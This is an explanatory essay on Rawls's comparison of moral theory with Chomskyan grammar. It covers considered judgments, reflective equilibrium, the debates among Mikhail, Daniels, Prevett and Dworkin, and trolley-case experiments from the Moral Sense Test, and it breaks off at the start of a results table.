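# Moral intuitions as data about moral competence: the analogy between ethics and linguistics

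## How Rawls compared moral theory with grammar

Moral philosophers often test a general principle against a verdict on a particular case. Suppose someone proposes that the right act is always the one with the best results overall. A critic describes a sheriff who could stop a deadly riot by framing an innocent man, and most people think that framing him would be wrong. The critic treats this verdict, or moral intuition, as evidence against the principle. It is less obvious why the intuition should count as evidence, or what it is evidence of.

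Linguists ask native speakers which strings of words sound right to them, and use the answers to work out a system of knowledge that the speakers have but mostly cannot put into words. In a few pages of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls suggested that moral theory might begin the same way. It would take people's considered judgments (roughly, those they make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain) as data about a mental capacity, and look for the principles that describe that capacity. From the late 1990s, a handful of philosophers and psychologists turned his suggestion into a research programme modelled on the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky.

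### What speakers know and cannot state

English speakers can shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish". But they can't shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's" (unless "Joe's" is a possessive). Practically every native speaker hears at once that the last sentence is wrong, but hardly any can say which rule it breaks.

The example comes from *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, a 2008 chapter by Hauser, Young and Cushman. They suggest that speakers follow a rule something like this: "'s" is too small a unit of sound to stand alone, so another word must come after it. That fits the four sentences above, but it does not explain why "Frank is more foolish at work than Joe's at home" sounds just as bad, since two words follow the "'s". A better guess is that speakers avoid shortening "is" when the word that belongs right after it has been left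 out, as the second "foolish" has here. Linguists work in much this way. They propose a rule, work out what it predicts for a new sentence, ask speakers how the sentence sounds, and revise the rule if the prediction is wrong. The answers are the data, and speakers can give them without knowing any theory.

Chomsky calls the knowledge behind such answers competence. It consists of the largely unconscious principles that let a person produce and understand an unlimited range of sentences. Performance is the use of that knowledge in actual speech, and Hauser and colleagues point out that what a person says also depends on whether she is tired, happy, quarrelling with her lover or addressing a full stadium. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows English, so a linguist who treated every slip of the tongue as a fact about grammar would describe the grammar wrongly.

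The Joe sentence also shows the difference between operative principles, which produce a person's judgments, and express principles, which the person states when asked to explain them. Hauser and colleagues illustrate this difference with baseball. When a fielder runs to the right spot to catch a fly ball, his brain must be working out something about where the ball will land. He may also know that the ball follows a parabola, but he doesn't use that knowledge to get there, and a fielder who has never heard of parabolas may catch just as well.

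Each of these ideas has a moral counterpart. Moral competence is the system of moral knowledge in a person's mind that makes moral judgments possible. On this view, it consists of a moral grammar, a set of largely unconscious rules and concepts. Moral performance is the person's actual use of that system, which can be affected by hunger, distraction or anger with the accused. Operative principles are the ones that produce a person's judgments, while express principles are the ones the person states. For example, a man who says that lying is always wrong may see nothing wrong in misleading his wife about her surprise party, so the principle he states is not the one that produced his judgment.

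This last distinction affects what psychologists should measure. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated the study of moral development for much of the twentieth century, took children's stated reasons as their main evidence. Hauser and colleagues compare this to studying how a child uses "is" and "'s" by asking her to explain why nobody says "Where Frank's?". If operative principles are mostly unconscious, researchers should collect people's verdicts and treat their explanations separately.

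The line between competence and performance is harder to draw in ethics than in grammar. Hauser and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of their view. In the strong version, an unconscious analysis of causes, intentions and consequences produces the verdict, and emotion comes afterwards, as part of performance. A person whose emotional circuits had stopped working would therefore still judge normally, though she might behave very badly. The weak version requires only that some such analysis takes place before emotion or reasoning can begin, which almost anyone could accept. So anyone who treats a feeling of disgust or sympathy as interference with performance, like tiredness, has already taken a side on how moral judgment works.

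### The comparison in section 9

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* defends two principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them in the "original position", an imagined situation in which nobody knows what their place in society will be. Section 9 explains what sort of thing a moral theory is. Most of the section is the same in the 1971 original and the 1999 revised edition.

Rawls begins by assuming that, under normal social circumstances, everyone past a certain age and with the necessary intelligence develops a sense of justice. This is a skill in judging things just or unjust and giving reasons for those judgments, together with some desire to act on them. He then notes that this capacity must be complicated, since people are ready to make a potentially infinite number and variety of judgments. Someone who has never thought about how to divide a lottery win between two friends,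 one of whom bought the ticket with the other's money, will still have a view on it.

If that is right, nobody can describe the capacity by listing verdicts. Rawls asks instead for a set of principles that, together with a person's beliefs and knowledge of the circumstances, would lead to the person's judgments and the reasons that support them, if the person applied the principles conscientiously and intelligently. He writes that one may think of moral theory "at first" as the attempt to describe our moral capacity in this sense, and he stresses that this view is provisional.

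The point about infinity is older than the linguistics. Mikhail (2011), in *The Basic Elements of Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, opens the discussion with a passage from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume reasoned that because our duties are in a manner infinite, nature could not have implanted a separate instinct for each, so a few general principles must lie behind them all. A finite mind that can judge endlessly many new cases must have some general way of doing so, but this does not show that it uses rules resembling a grammar. A person might also reach a verdict on any new case by comparing it with remembered ones.

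Rawls says that describing a native speaker's sense of grammaticalness means formulating explicit principles that sort sentences as the speaker does. He cites the opening pages of Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) for the claim that this takes theoretical constructions far beyond the rules people can recite. He thinks the situation is "presumably" similar in moral theory. Familiar precepts of common sense will probably not characterise the sense of justice, and a correct account may eventually need fairly sophisticated mathematics. The comparison was partly a defence of his own book, since a reader might think the original position too elaborate a device for explaining why slavery is unjust, just as a speaker might doubt that explaining a contraction needs so much theory.

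The analogy is looser in two places than its later admirers tend to allow. First, Rawls wants principles that yield people's supporting reasons along with their verdicts, whereas no linguist expects a grammar to yield speakers' explanations of why "Joe's" sounds wrong. The programme that grew out of section 9 classes those explanations with express principles, and they may be quite mistaken. Second, Rawls describes what would happen *were* people to apply the principles. Two sets of principles can yield exactly the same verdicts while only one is at work in the mind, just as one child can multiply by repeated addition and another from a memorised table and get the same answers. Chomsky distinguished observational adequacy, which a theory has if it fits the recorded judgments, from descriptive adequacy, which it has if it also correctly describes the competence behind them. Rawls's wording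 requires principles that match people's judgments, but leaves open whether they must also be the ones people use.

Rawls changed the passage comparing moral theory with grammar in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*. The 1971 text says in a footnote that the comparison with linguistics "is of course new". It later returns to grammar twice, to discuss whether learning a theory might change the judgments it describes and how much one person's sense of grammar reveals about language in general. The 1999 edition keeps the central comparison but drops the footnote's sentence and both later remarks. It also adds the qualification that a theory of justice is a theory of the moral sentiments "in its initial stages at least". Rawls seems to have wanted to rely on the analogy somewhat less. According to the preface, he made the revisions in 1975 for the German translation, so they cannot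 be a response to the research programme that others later built on the passage.

### From a few pages to a research programme

Rawls worked on his method in ethics before he compared moral theory with grammar. He finished a doctoral dissertation on ethical knowledge in 1950 and published a paper on a decision procedure for ethics in 1951. Section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* follows the general point of view of that paper. According to Hauser and colleagues, he had largely lost interest in moral psychology by the mid-1970s.

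Others picked the idea up slowly. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a likeness between moral and linguistic knowledge in 1977 and returned to it in 1999. The philosopher Susan Dwyer also published on it that year, and John Mikhail made it the subject of his dissertation in 2000. Mikhail's version was the most detailed, and it grew into the book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), whose main argument is that Rawls was right to think a theory of moral cognition can usefully be modelled on aspects of Chomsky's linguistics. Marc Hauser brought the idea to a wider public in a 2006 book, two years before the chapter he wrote with Liane Young and Fiery Cushman.

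In *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, a reply to that chapter, the philosopher Ron Mallon grants that the analogy can be very useful as a guide to research even if it turns out to be weak. This is a sensible view, because an analogy can suggest which experiments to run, but the results have to be judged without relying on it.

The programme claims more than Rawls did. Chomsky's linguistics includes universal grammar, a theory of the initial state from which every child's language grows. Hauser and colleagues propose a similar universal moral grammar, a shared set of principles with certain settings that each culture fixes differently. Rawls says only that the sense of justice develops under normal social circumstances and that the more obvious principles of learning will not account for it. He does not say that any moral principle is inborn, so someone could accept all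 of section 9 and still reject universal moral grammar.

### Seven questions and one kind of object

Mikhail divides the subject into seven questions and, for each, names the kind of adequacy a theory would have if it answered that question correctly.

| Question | Adequacy |
|---|---|
| What does moral knowledge consist of? | Descriptive |
| How do people acquire it? | Explanatory |
| How do they put it to use? | Behavioural |
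| How does the brain realise it? | Neurocognitive |
| How did it evolve in the species? | Evolutionary |
| Which moral principles are justified? | Normative |
| How can anyone justify a moral principle? | Metaethical |

The top five rows copy questions that Chomsky asked about language. The bottom two have no real parallel in linguistics, since nobody asks whether the English rule for shortening "is" is justified. Rawls's analogy mainly concerns what moral knowledge consists of and how people acquire it. He writes in section 9 that common-sense precepts will not adequately characterise the sense of justice and that the more obvious learning principles will not yield it.

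The order of the rows also matters, because a researcher who wants to know how children acquire moral knowledge, or which parts of the brain hold it, first needs at least a rough account of what that knowledge is. Hauser and colleagues similarly complain that psychologists argue over whether reason or emotion produces moral judgments without first describing the computations that produce them. Their own sketch treats actions somewhat as a grammarian treats words, focusing on how the elements of agent, intention, action, recipient and harm combine. "Mother gratuitously hits 3-year-old son" and "3-year-old son gratuitously hits mother" contain the same elements, but most people condemn the mother far more readily than the boy. Unlike a stored list of verdicts, a principle stated in terms of such roles can apply to people and acts the judge has never encountered.

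The programme assumes that there is something definite to describe, and it adapts another term from Chomsky to name it. He used "I-language" for the system internal to an individual speaker's mind, as distinct from a public language such as "English", with its dictionaries and disputed borders. I-morality is likewise the moral system internal to an individual mind. It is neither a society's code nor the set of true moral principles, if there are any. Two members of one congregation may recite the same commandments and have different I-moralities. A gangster has an I-morality too, because "moral" here refers to a subject matter and does not imply approval.

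### One verdict as two data

The entry on intuition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "Torturing a cat for fun is wrong" as an example of a proposition that seems true when one considers it. Suppose Anna hears that a neighbour's son has done this, and judges that he acted wrongly. A moral theorist writes down Anna's judgment. The theorist may now have either of two quite different things on paper.

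On the psychological reading, the datum is that Anna judges that the boy acted wrongly. On the propositional reading, the datum is that the boy acted wrongly, and Anna is only the theorist's source for it. *A Defense of the Evidential-Role View of Intuitions* credits the philosophers Earlenbaugh and Molyneux with the terms "intuitings" for the mental states and "intuiteds" for their contents.

The two data count against different theories. Take the principle that an act is right whenever it produces more pleasure than pain, and suppose that the boy enjoyed himself enormously and the cat died quickly. The principle is false if the datum is that he acted wrongly, but it may still be true if the datum is that Anna judges that he did. Her judgment counts only against the hypothesis that this principle lies behind her verdicts, and a defender of the principle can accept the datum and say that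 Anna is mistaken.

The two readings also differ when people disagree. If Boris, after equally calm thought, sees nothing wrong in what the boy did, then on the psychological reading the theorist has two compatible facts, one about each person. On the propositional reading, Anna and Boris cannot both be right, and the theorist must decide whom to believe.

Linguists can mostly ignore this distinction. If Anna rejects a sentence that Boris accepts, and neither has made a slip, the linguist concludes that they speak slightly different varieties of English and describes both. The fact that the sentence is ill-formed in Anna's English is little more than a fact about her competence, so the two readings nearly coincide. Most people don't think of moral wrongness this way. They believe that the boy's act would have been wrong even if Anna, or everyone, had approved of it. Whether they are right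 is a question for metaethics, but as long as it stays open, the step from what a competent person judges to what is so needs an argument in ethics, even though it is harmless in linguistics.

In Section 9, Rawls speaks of "a definite if limited class of facts" against which to check principles, namely a person's considered judgments once reflection has brought them and the person's principles into agreement. But "judgment" can mean an act of judging or the thing judged. His phrase fits either, and the section does not settle which he had in mind. He seems to want facts about minds when he describes theory as characterising a capacity, but he seems to need more than that when he offers his principles as ones his readers should accept.

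Some philosophers think the psychological reading is a mistake. Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, holds that what philosophers call intuitions are ordinary applications of our capacities for judgment, and that a kind of scepticism about those capacities pushes us to describe our evidence as facts about our own inner states. On his view, someone who sees that it is raining has the rain as evidence, and retreats to "it looks to me as if it is raining" only under pressure from a sceptic. This is a plausible diagnosis of how philosophers talk about their evidence, but it does not apply to a researcher like Mikhail, who chooses the psychological reading because he wants to find out about the mind, and facts about what people judge are the proper evidence for that. Both readings are legitimate. Problems arise when someone gathers evidence on the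 psychological reading and announces a result on the propositional one.

The psychological reading may turn moral theory into descriptive psychology. If the data are facts about what people judge, the best theory of the data would seem to be a theory of people, which critics have called mere anthropology. Rawls hoped moral theory would do more than describe these judgments. He thought that an accurate account of our moral conceptions might make questions of meaning and justification much easier to answer, and he compared this to how technical results since Frege and Cantor had transformed the philosophy of logic and mathematics.

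Rawls had no occasion to ask whether a machine that reproduces people's moral verdicts has learned the principles behind them. Researchers can now collect these verdicts in great numbers and train a model to predict them. The training data are psychological in that they record who judged what, under whatever conditions they judged. A model that predicts these records well has observational adequacy by construction. It might have acquired something like the operative principles behind the verdicts, or the express principles that people write down when they argue, or some regularity in the wording of the cases that no human judge relies on. We could not tell these possibilities apart from its score on the recorded verdicts, but each would lead to different verdicts on cases unlike any in the records.

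## One person's considered judgments as data

Rawls thought that only some moral judgments, from some people, were worth collecting. He first worked out which ones in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), twenty years before he compared moral theory with grammar. He wanted a reasonable way to decide whose interests should prevail when interests conflict. He proposed to identify a class of competent judges, select a class of their considered judgments, and look for principles that would lead anyone who applied them deliberately to the same verdicts.

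By 1971 Rawls was content with far fewer judges. He wrote that, for the purposes of *A Theory of Justice*, only the views of the reader and the author counted. Many moral philosophers work in a similar way, asking what one thoughtful person, usually themselves, thinks about one case after another.

### What Rawls asked of judges and judgments

In Rawls's 1951 paper, a competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows as much about the world as one can reasonably expect of an average person, and knows the facts of the case. She is also reasonable, by which he means that she follows the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, stays willing to change her mind, and tries to know her own biases. Finally, she understands the interests at stake, from her own life or by imagining them, well enough to weigh a stranger's interest as carefully as her own.

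Rawls deliberately left the judge's beliefs about right and wrong off this list. He hoped to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to follow it, and the argument would be circular if he had defined competent judges as the people who follow it. He chose the listed traits because experience shows that people need them to find things out. He contrasted his method with ideologies, which reserve moral insight for some race or class on grounds that have no known connection with gaining knowledge.

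Even a competent judge can judge badly on a bad day, so Rawls's paper also sets seven conditions on the judgment itself.

| Condition | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for her verdict | Fear obstructs justice |
| She does not stand to gain from it | Partiality obstructs justice too |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one | People have had a chance to reflect on problems they know |
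| She has looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned | Without the facts, only luck could make her decision just |
| She feels certain of it | Judgments that seem confused even to the judge are less worth studying |
| Competent judges at other times and places give the same verdict on similar cases | It is unreasonable to trust a verdict on which competent people disagree |
| She does not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles | Nobody can honestly test a principle against verdicts that it produced |

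Rawls calls a judgment that meets the last condition "intuitive", but it need not be hasty. The judge may spend a week on the facts, think through the effects of each option and even rely on a rule of common sense, such as that people ought to keep their promises. But if a utilitarian settles every case by working out which act produces the most happiness, the fit between her verdicts and utilitarianism is worthless as evidence, because she used the theory to reach them. Similarly, if a speaker rejects "Who did you go with?" because a teacher once told him never to end a sentence with a preposition, a linguist can't use that judgment as evidence.

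Rawls requires only that judges find no conscious use of principles when they introspect. Principles may still shape their judgments without their knowledge, and those are the principles that interest anyone looking for a moral grammar.

Rawls's demand for agreement suits the search for an individual's moral competence less well. He says that if a third of the judges decide one way, a third the opposite way, and the rest do not know, none of their verdicts count as considered judgments. A linguist who followed this rule with a group of Scots and Texans would discard everything on which their dialects differ. Likewise, a theorist who applies Rawls's condition can never discover that two competent people have different moral competences, because the condition removes the evidence. His ban on imaginary cases would be even more awkward for the later research programme, which relies heavily on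 stories about runaway trolleys.

In 1951, though, Rawls compared ethics with inductive logic, the study of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, and was not yet looking for anything in the mind. He called the principles he wanted an "explication" of the considered judgments. An explication need only yield the right verdicts when someone applies it consciously. Rawls insisted that it is not a theory of what causes the judgments, and his method would work equally well whether they came from a perception of moral qualities or from feelings that had social causes.

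### The shorter list of 1971

Section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* defines considered judgments as those in which our moral capacities are most likely to appear without distortion. Rawls sets aside judgments that a person makes hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain one way or the other. He also presumes that she has the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. He no longer requires that the case be real or that other judges agree. He also does not repeat the ban on consciously applying principles, although he still speaks in section 4 of the judgments that we "now make intuitively".

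The purpose of the conditions has also shifted a little. The 1951 conditions were supposed to select the judgments most likely to be correct, while the 1971 conditions are supposed to select judgments that show a capacity without distortion, which is much closer to what a linguist wants from a speaker. Rawls does not separate the two purposes, and he still says that frightened or self-interested judgments are likely to be wrong. The difference hardly matters for fear and greed, which spoil a judgment for either purpose.

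A man might think, calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain, that his daughters' education matters less than his sons'. On the psychological reading of the evidence, his verdict looks like an excellent sample of his sense of justice, but on the propositional reading it is a very poor guide to what is just. Rawls's 1951 conditions might have excluded him, since they require a competent judge to be able to imagine what an education would mean to the girls, but the 1971 list alone does not.

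### Telling a mistake from a conviction

Both lists help a theorist to separate competence from performance, but nobody can draw this line without some idea of what the competence is.

Prevett (1990), in *In Defense of a Linguistic Model for Reflective Equilibrium in Ethics*, illustrates the difficulty with an example. Suppose that judging other people's claims well takes empathy, which involves imagining oneself in their position. Someone who recently escaped poverty may find this so painful that he avoids it without noticing and judges a poor applicant harshly. If empathy is part of moral competence, his harshness is a performance error. But someone else might hold that moral competence consists in applying impartial rules and that sympathy for particular people interferes with it. On that view, his harsh verdict could be accurate, and his soft-hearted colleagues would be the ones making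 errors. He may be calm, confident and disinterested, so Rawls's list does not settle whether his verdict is an error.

This dependence on theory seems to let theorists dismiss contrary judgments too easily. A utilitarian might have to accept that the sheriff should frame an innocent man to stop the riot. When nearly everyone disagrees, the utilitarian could reply that they are all making a performance error, perhaps from squeamishness. If he may say this whenever he likes, no verdict could ever count against his principle.

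Linguists quite often overrule speakers' judgments. Most people who meet "The horse raced past the barn fell" think it is not a sentence, but linguists count it as grammatical. It means the same as "The horse that was raced past the barn fell", which everyone accepts, and it has the same structure as "The dog dragged by the collar bit its owner", which causes no trouble. People reject it because they take "raced" as the main verb, a guess that usually works, and then have no place for "fell". Once a linguist points this out, speakers often agree that the sentence is grammatical. Speakers also tend to reject "Buffalo buffalo buffalo" until they notice that "buffalo" can be a verb meaning to intimidate, so that the sentence has the same form as "Men admire women".

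In these cases the linguist has evidence of a mistake beyond the verdict's inconvenience for the grammar. Prevett proposes the same standard for ethics. A theorist may fairly discount a moral judgment if there is reason, independent of the theory under test, to think that some identifiable factor has interfered with something the ability to judge requires. Self-interest easily meets this standard, since people who agree on little else in ethics accept that it distorts judgment. Squeamishness might meet it too, but the utilitarian would have to show that it distorts people's judgment in cases where his principle is not in dispute. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, regards this treatment of awkward data as ordinary scientific method, in which a researcher may reject an observation as noise or explain it as the effect of interference.

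I think this answers the charge that calling a judgment a performance error is always arbitrary, but the linguist still has an advantage. The speaker who changes her mind about the horse sentence has noticed a meaning she had missed, and can now hear the sentence properly. Someone who gives up a moral verdict may have noticed something similar, or may just have lost an argument. Prevett also accepts that distortion is more widespread and systematic in moral judgment than in linguistic judgment, and harder to remove, because it can come from a person's upbringing or social position. Prevett would want further inquiry before accepting that the man with the daughters has shown us his competence. If he is otherwise committed to equality, an unconscious association of women with looking after others may be interfering with that competence. That may be right, but one would need to know a lot about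 him to tell.

### Following one judgment through

*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* gives an example of a judgment that gives way to a principle. People often blame others for characteristics that those people would have had even if they had chosen otherwise. When someone points out that this conflicts with the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such characteristics, the people doing the blaming frequently decide their blame was a mistake.

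Suppose Clara, who runs a small charity, thinks worse of her colleague Tom because he is timid. If his timidity has just lost her a large grant, and she stops blaming him once she calms down, the theorist discounts the judgment and learns little about her competence from it. If she still blames him a month later, the theorist tells her the rule about unchosen characteristics and asks her to think it over.

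Clara might still blame Tom because she thinks timid people can train themselves to speak up and he has never tried. The rule then does not excuse him, and the theorist can keep both the rule and her judgment. If she agrees that Tom could not have been otherwise and still blames him, the theorist keeps her judgment and, at least in describing Clara, has to give up the rule or add an exception to it.

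If Clara withdraws her blame instead, it is harder for the theorist to tell whether she held the rule all along and her blame was a slip, or whether she acquired the rule during the conversation. Her earlier verdicts would help. If she had already excused a stammerer and a clumsy waiter because they couldn't help it, the rule was probably among her operative principles. If she had blamed them both, she has probably changed her mind.

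In 1951 Rawls thought it desirable, "although not essential", to explain how a rejected judgment came about, for example by finding a false belief or a narrow bias behind it. This was reasonable for someone who wanted justifiable principles. But someone describing Clara's competence needs the explanation, because without it they don't know whether they have corrected an error or changed what they were studying.

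### Learning one's own principles

*A Theory of Justice* gives revision a larger role. Rawls says there that the best account of a person's sense of justice is the one that matches her judgments in reflective equilibrium. She reaches this state after weighing various accounts and either revising her judgments to fit one of them or keeping her original convictions. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, points out that the term names this state, although commentators often use it for a method.

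Rawls distinguishes narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow form, a person considers only descriptions of her sense of justice that roughly match her existing judgments, and she corrects a few irregularities. In the wide form, she considers every description to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, along with the philosophical arguments for each, and her sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift". Rawls thinks moral philosophy is concerned with the wide form. In 1975 he admitted that nobody can examine every possible conception, and suggested considering the main ones in the philosophical tradition instead.

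He also calls moral philosophy "Socratic", because people may want to change their considered judgments once they see the principles behind them, "even though these principles are a perfect fit". This goes beyond correcting mistakes. The man with the daughters might learn that he has been following a principle on which girls' interests count for half, see that it fits everything he has ever said, and be appalled. Hardly anyone reacts to a rule of grammar this way. An English speaker who finally learns why she can't say "Frank is more foolish than Joe's" doesn't decide to start saying it. Rawls thought a linguistic theory was unlikely to change our sense of grammar much, although he did not rule it out.

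If learning a theory can change a person's judgments, those judgments may not be evidence about a fixed capacity. Sometimes only a belief changes. An angler who becomes convinced that fish feel pain may decide that angling is wrong while keeping the same rule against causing needless pain. Reflection may also remove some distortion without changing the competence. But in a radical shift in the sense of justice, the competence itself seems to change. The person's earlier judgments are then evidence about the earlier state and her later judgments about the later one, so a researcher who pools them will describe neither correctly.

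Linguists can handle that sort of change. If an Englishwoman moves to Glasgow and begins to accept sentences she used to reject, they can describe her English before and after the move. Only the initial state is fixed in Chomsky's theory, and the same is true of universal moral grammar.

But she did not change her grammar because somebody gave her a good argument against it. If arguments often radically change adults' sense of justice, then that sense looks less like a grammar and more like a set of opinions. Rawls does not say in his text how often this happens, and one person's philosophical reflection is a poor way to find out.

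### Daniels's objection

The philosopher Norman Daniels thought that revision of this kind breaks the analogy. In *On Some Methods of Ethics and Linguistics* (1980), he accepts that linguists often overrule speakers, and he suggests moral counterparts for the errors linguists recognise. A judgment someone makes in a state likely to mislead him is like what a tired or drunk speaker says. A person who overlooks some feature of a case until he sees a similar one is like a listener whose short-term memory fails.

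Daniels objects that linguists and moral philosophers have different grounds for rejecting a person's judgments. A linguist can overrule an ordinary speaker only by arguing that her verdict does not reflect her competence, whereas a moral philosopher can ask a person to give up a verdict that reflects her competence perfectly. The philosopher's reason is that the verdict conflicts with principles that have better support from other theories, such as a theory of what persons are or of the role of morality in society. Daniels's wide reflective equilibrium requires considered judgments, principles and these background theories all to fit together. At best, he says, the result describes a hypothetical competency, the one a person would have if certain arguments had persuaded her. He concludes that describing people's actual competency is not the main task of moral philosophers, who have to choose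 between competing moral conceptions.

Prevett replies that the restriction on linguists applies only to the untutored judgments of ordinary speakers, and that linguists reject each other's theoretical judgments for all sorts of reasons. Ethics might work the same way. A theorist could overrule a person's least theoretical judgments only by claiming that they were distorted, but could reject the rest on wider grounds. She adds that moral competence is probably open to many more kinds of interference than linguistic competence, so a theorist could revise a great many judgments by appealing only to performance error.

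She also denies that linguistics has to be about speakers' competence. Speakers' judgments may be good evidence about which sentences are grammatical, in which case competence matters because it makes those judgments reliable. A moral theory could likewise be about right and wrong, with the judgments of competent people as its evidence.

Mikhail instead defends the analogy by accepting that linguistics is about the mind and arguing that Rawls's moral theory is too. Rawls wrote in 1975 that the moral theorist is "investigating an aspect of human psychology, the structure of our moral sensibility", and he drew the distinction between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium within that inquiry. Daniels stipulates that wide reflective equilibrium has a different target and then concludes that it differs from linguistics, which Mikhail calls "a terminological sleight of hand".

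He seems to be right about what Rawls wrote, but Daniels's main point doesn't depend on how Rawls defined his terms. If reflection on philosophical arguments transforms a person's sense of justice, the change may be an improvement, and it may also be evidence about how human minds respond to arguments, but it isn't evidence about which principles she was using before. Prevett's last reply doesn't help either, since it saves the analogy by giving up the claim that moral theory describes a mental system, and Mikhail's whole programme rests on that claim.

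The analogy between ethics and linguistics works best for narrow reflective equilibrium, in which the theorist removes errors from a person's convictions but otherwise leaves them alone. Rawls considered this kind less interesting for moral philosophy, but it is more useful for finding out what moral competence contains.

### Dworkin's two models

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin liked the linguistic analogy better than most of Rawls's early readers did. In 1973 he asked why it should matter that people in the original position would choose certain principles, and what adjusting principles and judgments to each other assumes about moral intuitions. Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* describes the two models Dworkin considered.

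On the natural model, intuitions are something like observations of an independent moral reality, while on the constructive model they are material for a consistent scheme of principles on which a community can publicly act. Suppose a councillor feels sure that it would be unfair to evict one family and fair to evict another, but can find no relevant difference between them. If the natural model is right, she can keep both convictions and trust that there is an explanation she hasn't found, as an astronomer might keep two observations he can't yet reconcile. If the constructive model is right, she has to give one up, because both families are entitled to know the principle on which the council is acting.

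Dworkin thought that Rawls needed the constructive model because, on the natural model, it is hard to see why a theorist may amend an intuition just to get a better fit. Scientists shouldn't alter their observations to suit a theory. Weissbord is not satisfied with the constructive model either. Dworkin points out that people who reason on the constructive model hold their convictions sincerely. Weissbord objects that people would be just as sincere on the natural model, so their sincerity gives no reason to think the convictions are sound.

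Mikhail argues in *Elements of Moral Cognition* that Rawls was describing an I-morality, a system internal to one person's mind, and that intuitions are evidence about that system. He rejects both models as readings of Rawls because they place the subject matter of moral theory outside the individual's head, in a moral reality or in a community's public principles. Similarly, a speaker who rejects "Frank is more foolish than Joe's" is giving evidence of what she knows about English, rather than observing an independent realm of grammatical truth or helping to write public rules for the language.

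This fits section 9 well, where Rawls talks about describing our sense of justice, but it fits section 4 less well, where he uses reflective equilibrium to defend the original position. Dworkin was mainly asking what could make that defence work. Mikhail himself points out that the two sections describe reflective equilibrium differently, although he thinks that one set of principles could both describe people's sense of justice and be justified.

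If Mikhail is right about section 9, a philosopher who relies on her own intuitions has two jobs at once. Rawls warned in 1975 that people who study their own judgments must keep the theorist's job separate from that of applying the moral views they happen to hold. But someone who has defended a theory of justice for ten years can't easily tell whether she is still judging cases without consciously applying it, as Rawls's 1951 conditions require, so she has good reason to ask people who have no theory to defend.

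## Experiments with nearly identical moral cases

A philosopher who asks strangers for moral verdicts still has to find out which features of a story they are responding to. Linguists handle the same problem with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a single feature. Someone who accepts "than Joe is" but rejects "than Joe's" must be responding to the contraction, because nothing else has changed.

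Moral philosophers were comparing stories in much the same way before psychologists did. Philippa Foot wrote in 1967 about the driver of a runaway tram, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later worked through many variations. They relied mainly on their own judgments. The researchers who revived Rawls's analogy presented the same stories to thousands of people with no training in philosophy.

The stories in these experiments are deliberately far-fetched. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) argue that nobody has a personal attachment to an invented stranger on a railway track, whereas most people have already made up their minds about abortion or euthanasia. Researchers can also change an invented story one detail at a time, as vision scientists do with striped patterns. Hauser and colleagues concede that the method covers only a fragment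 of moral psychology. It also measures what people judge to be permissible, which may differ from what they would do.

### Denise, Frank, Ned and Oscar

Four of these stories became the standard set. In each, a runaway trolley (a train in the 2007 version) will kill five people unless someone acts, and acting will kill one.

Denise is a passenger on the trolley. The driver has fainted, and she can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Frank is on a footbridge over the track. Only a very heavy weight will stop the trolley, and the only one available is a large man with a backpack. Frank can shove him off the bridge.

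Most people approve of Denise and condemn Frank. If they only counted deaths, they would approve of both acts, and if they followed a flat rule against killing, they would condemn both. But the two stories are a poor minimal pair, because they differ in at least three ways. First, Frank needs the man's death, or at least his body in the trolley's path, so the harm is a means to his goal. For Denise, the death is a by-product, since her plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. Second, Frank puts a man who was safe into danger, while Denise redirects a danger that already exists. Third, Frank uses his hands on the man.

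The cases of Ned and Oscar remove two of these differences, since neither man touches anyone and both redirect an existing danger. Each can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, which loops back to the main track before it reaches the five. On Ned's loop there is a heavy man whose body would slow the trolley enough for the five to escape. If he weren't there, the trolley would come round the loop and hit them. On Oscar's loop there is a heavy object that would slow the trolley, with a man standing in front of it. Oscar's plan would still work if that man walked away. So Ned uses a man as a means, while Oscar kills one as a by-product.

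Anyone who condemns Ned and approves of Oscar is judging in line with the principle of double effect. Under this principle, it may be permissible to cause a foreseen harm for the sake of a greater good, but not to use the harm as the means to that good.

The texts of these two stories differ in other ways too, although Hauser and colleagues describe them as otherwise identical. Only Oscar's story mentions that the driver faints, and only it has a sentence about the train rushing toward the five men. Ned's story includes the phrase "the heavy object is a man", which might by itself put some readers off. Linguists would worry about such differences in a pair of sentences, and the worry is greater here because the difference in verdicts was modest.

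### The Moral Sense Test

Hauser's group put the stories on a website called the Moral Sense Test and let anyone take part. Between September 2003 and January 2004, about 5,000 people judged the four cases. They came from 120 countries, but most were from English-speaking ones. In the comparison of Denise with Frank, 2,218 of the 2,646 people were from the United States.

Each visitor read four stories, one to a page and in random order. Three were dilemmas and one was a control with an obvious answer, such as whether a driver may switch his train to an empty track. After each story, the visitor said whether the act was morally permissible. The researchers excluded the 2.7% who failed a control and six people who had answered a dilemma in under four seconds. The remaining verdicts only partly meet Rawls's standard for considered judgments. The visitors had nothing to gain and no reason to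 be afraid, but these exclusions are a weak test of calm reflection, so nobody knows how carefully they thought.

The analysis of verdicts used only each person's first answer, because someone who has just condemned Frank may judge Denise more harshly to seem consistent. The figures for Ned and Oscar therefore compare different groups of people.

| Case | The one death is | Permissible, 2007 article (95% interval) | Permissible, 2008 chapter |
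|---|---|---|---|
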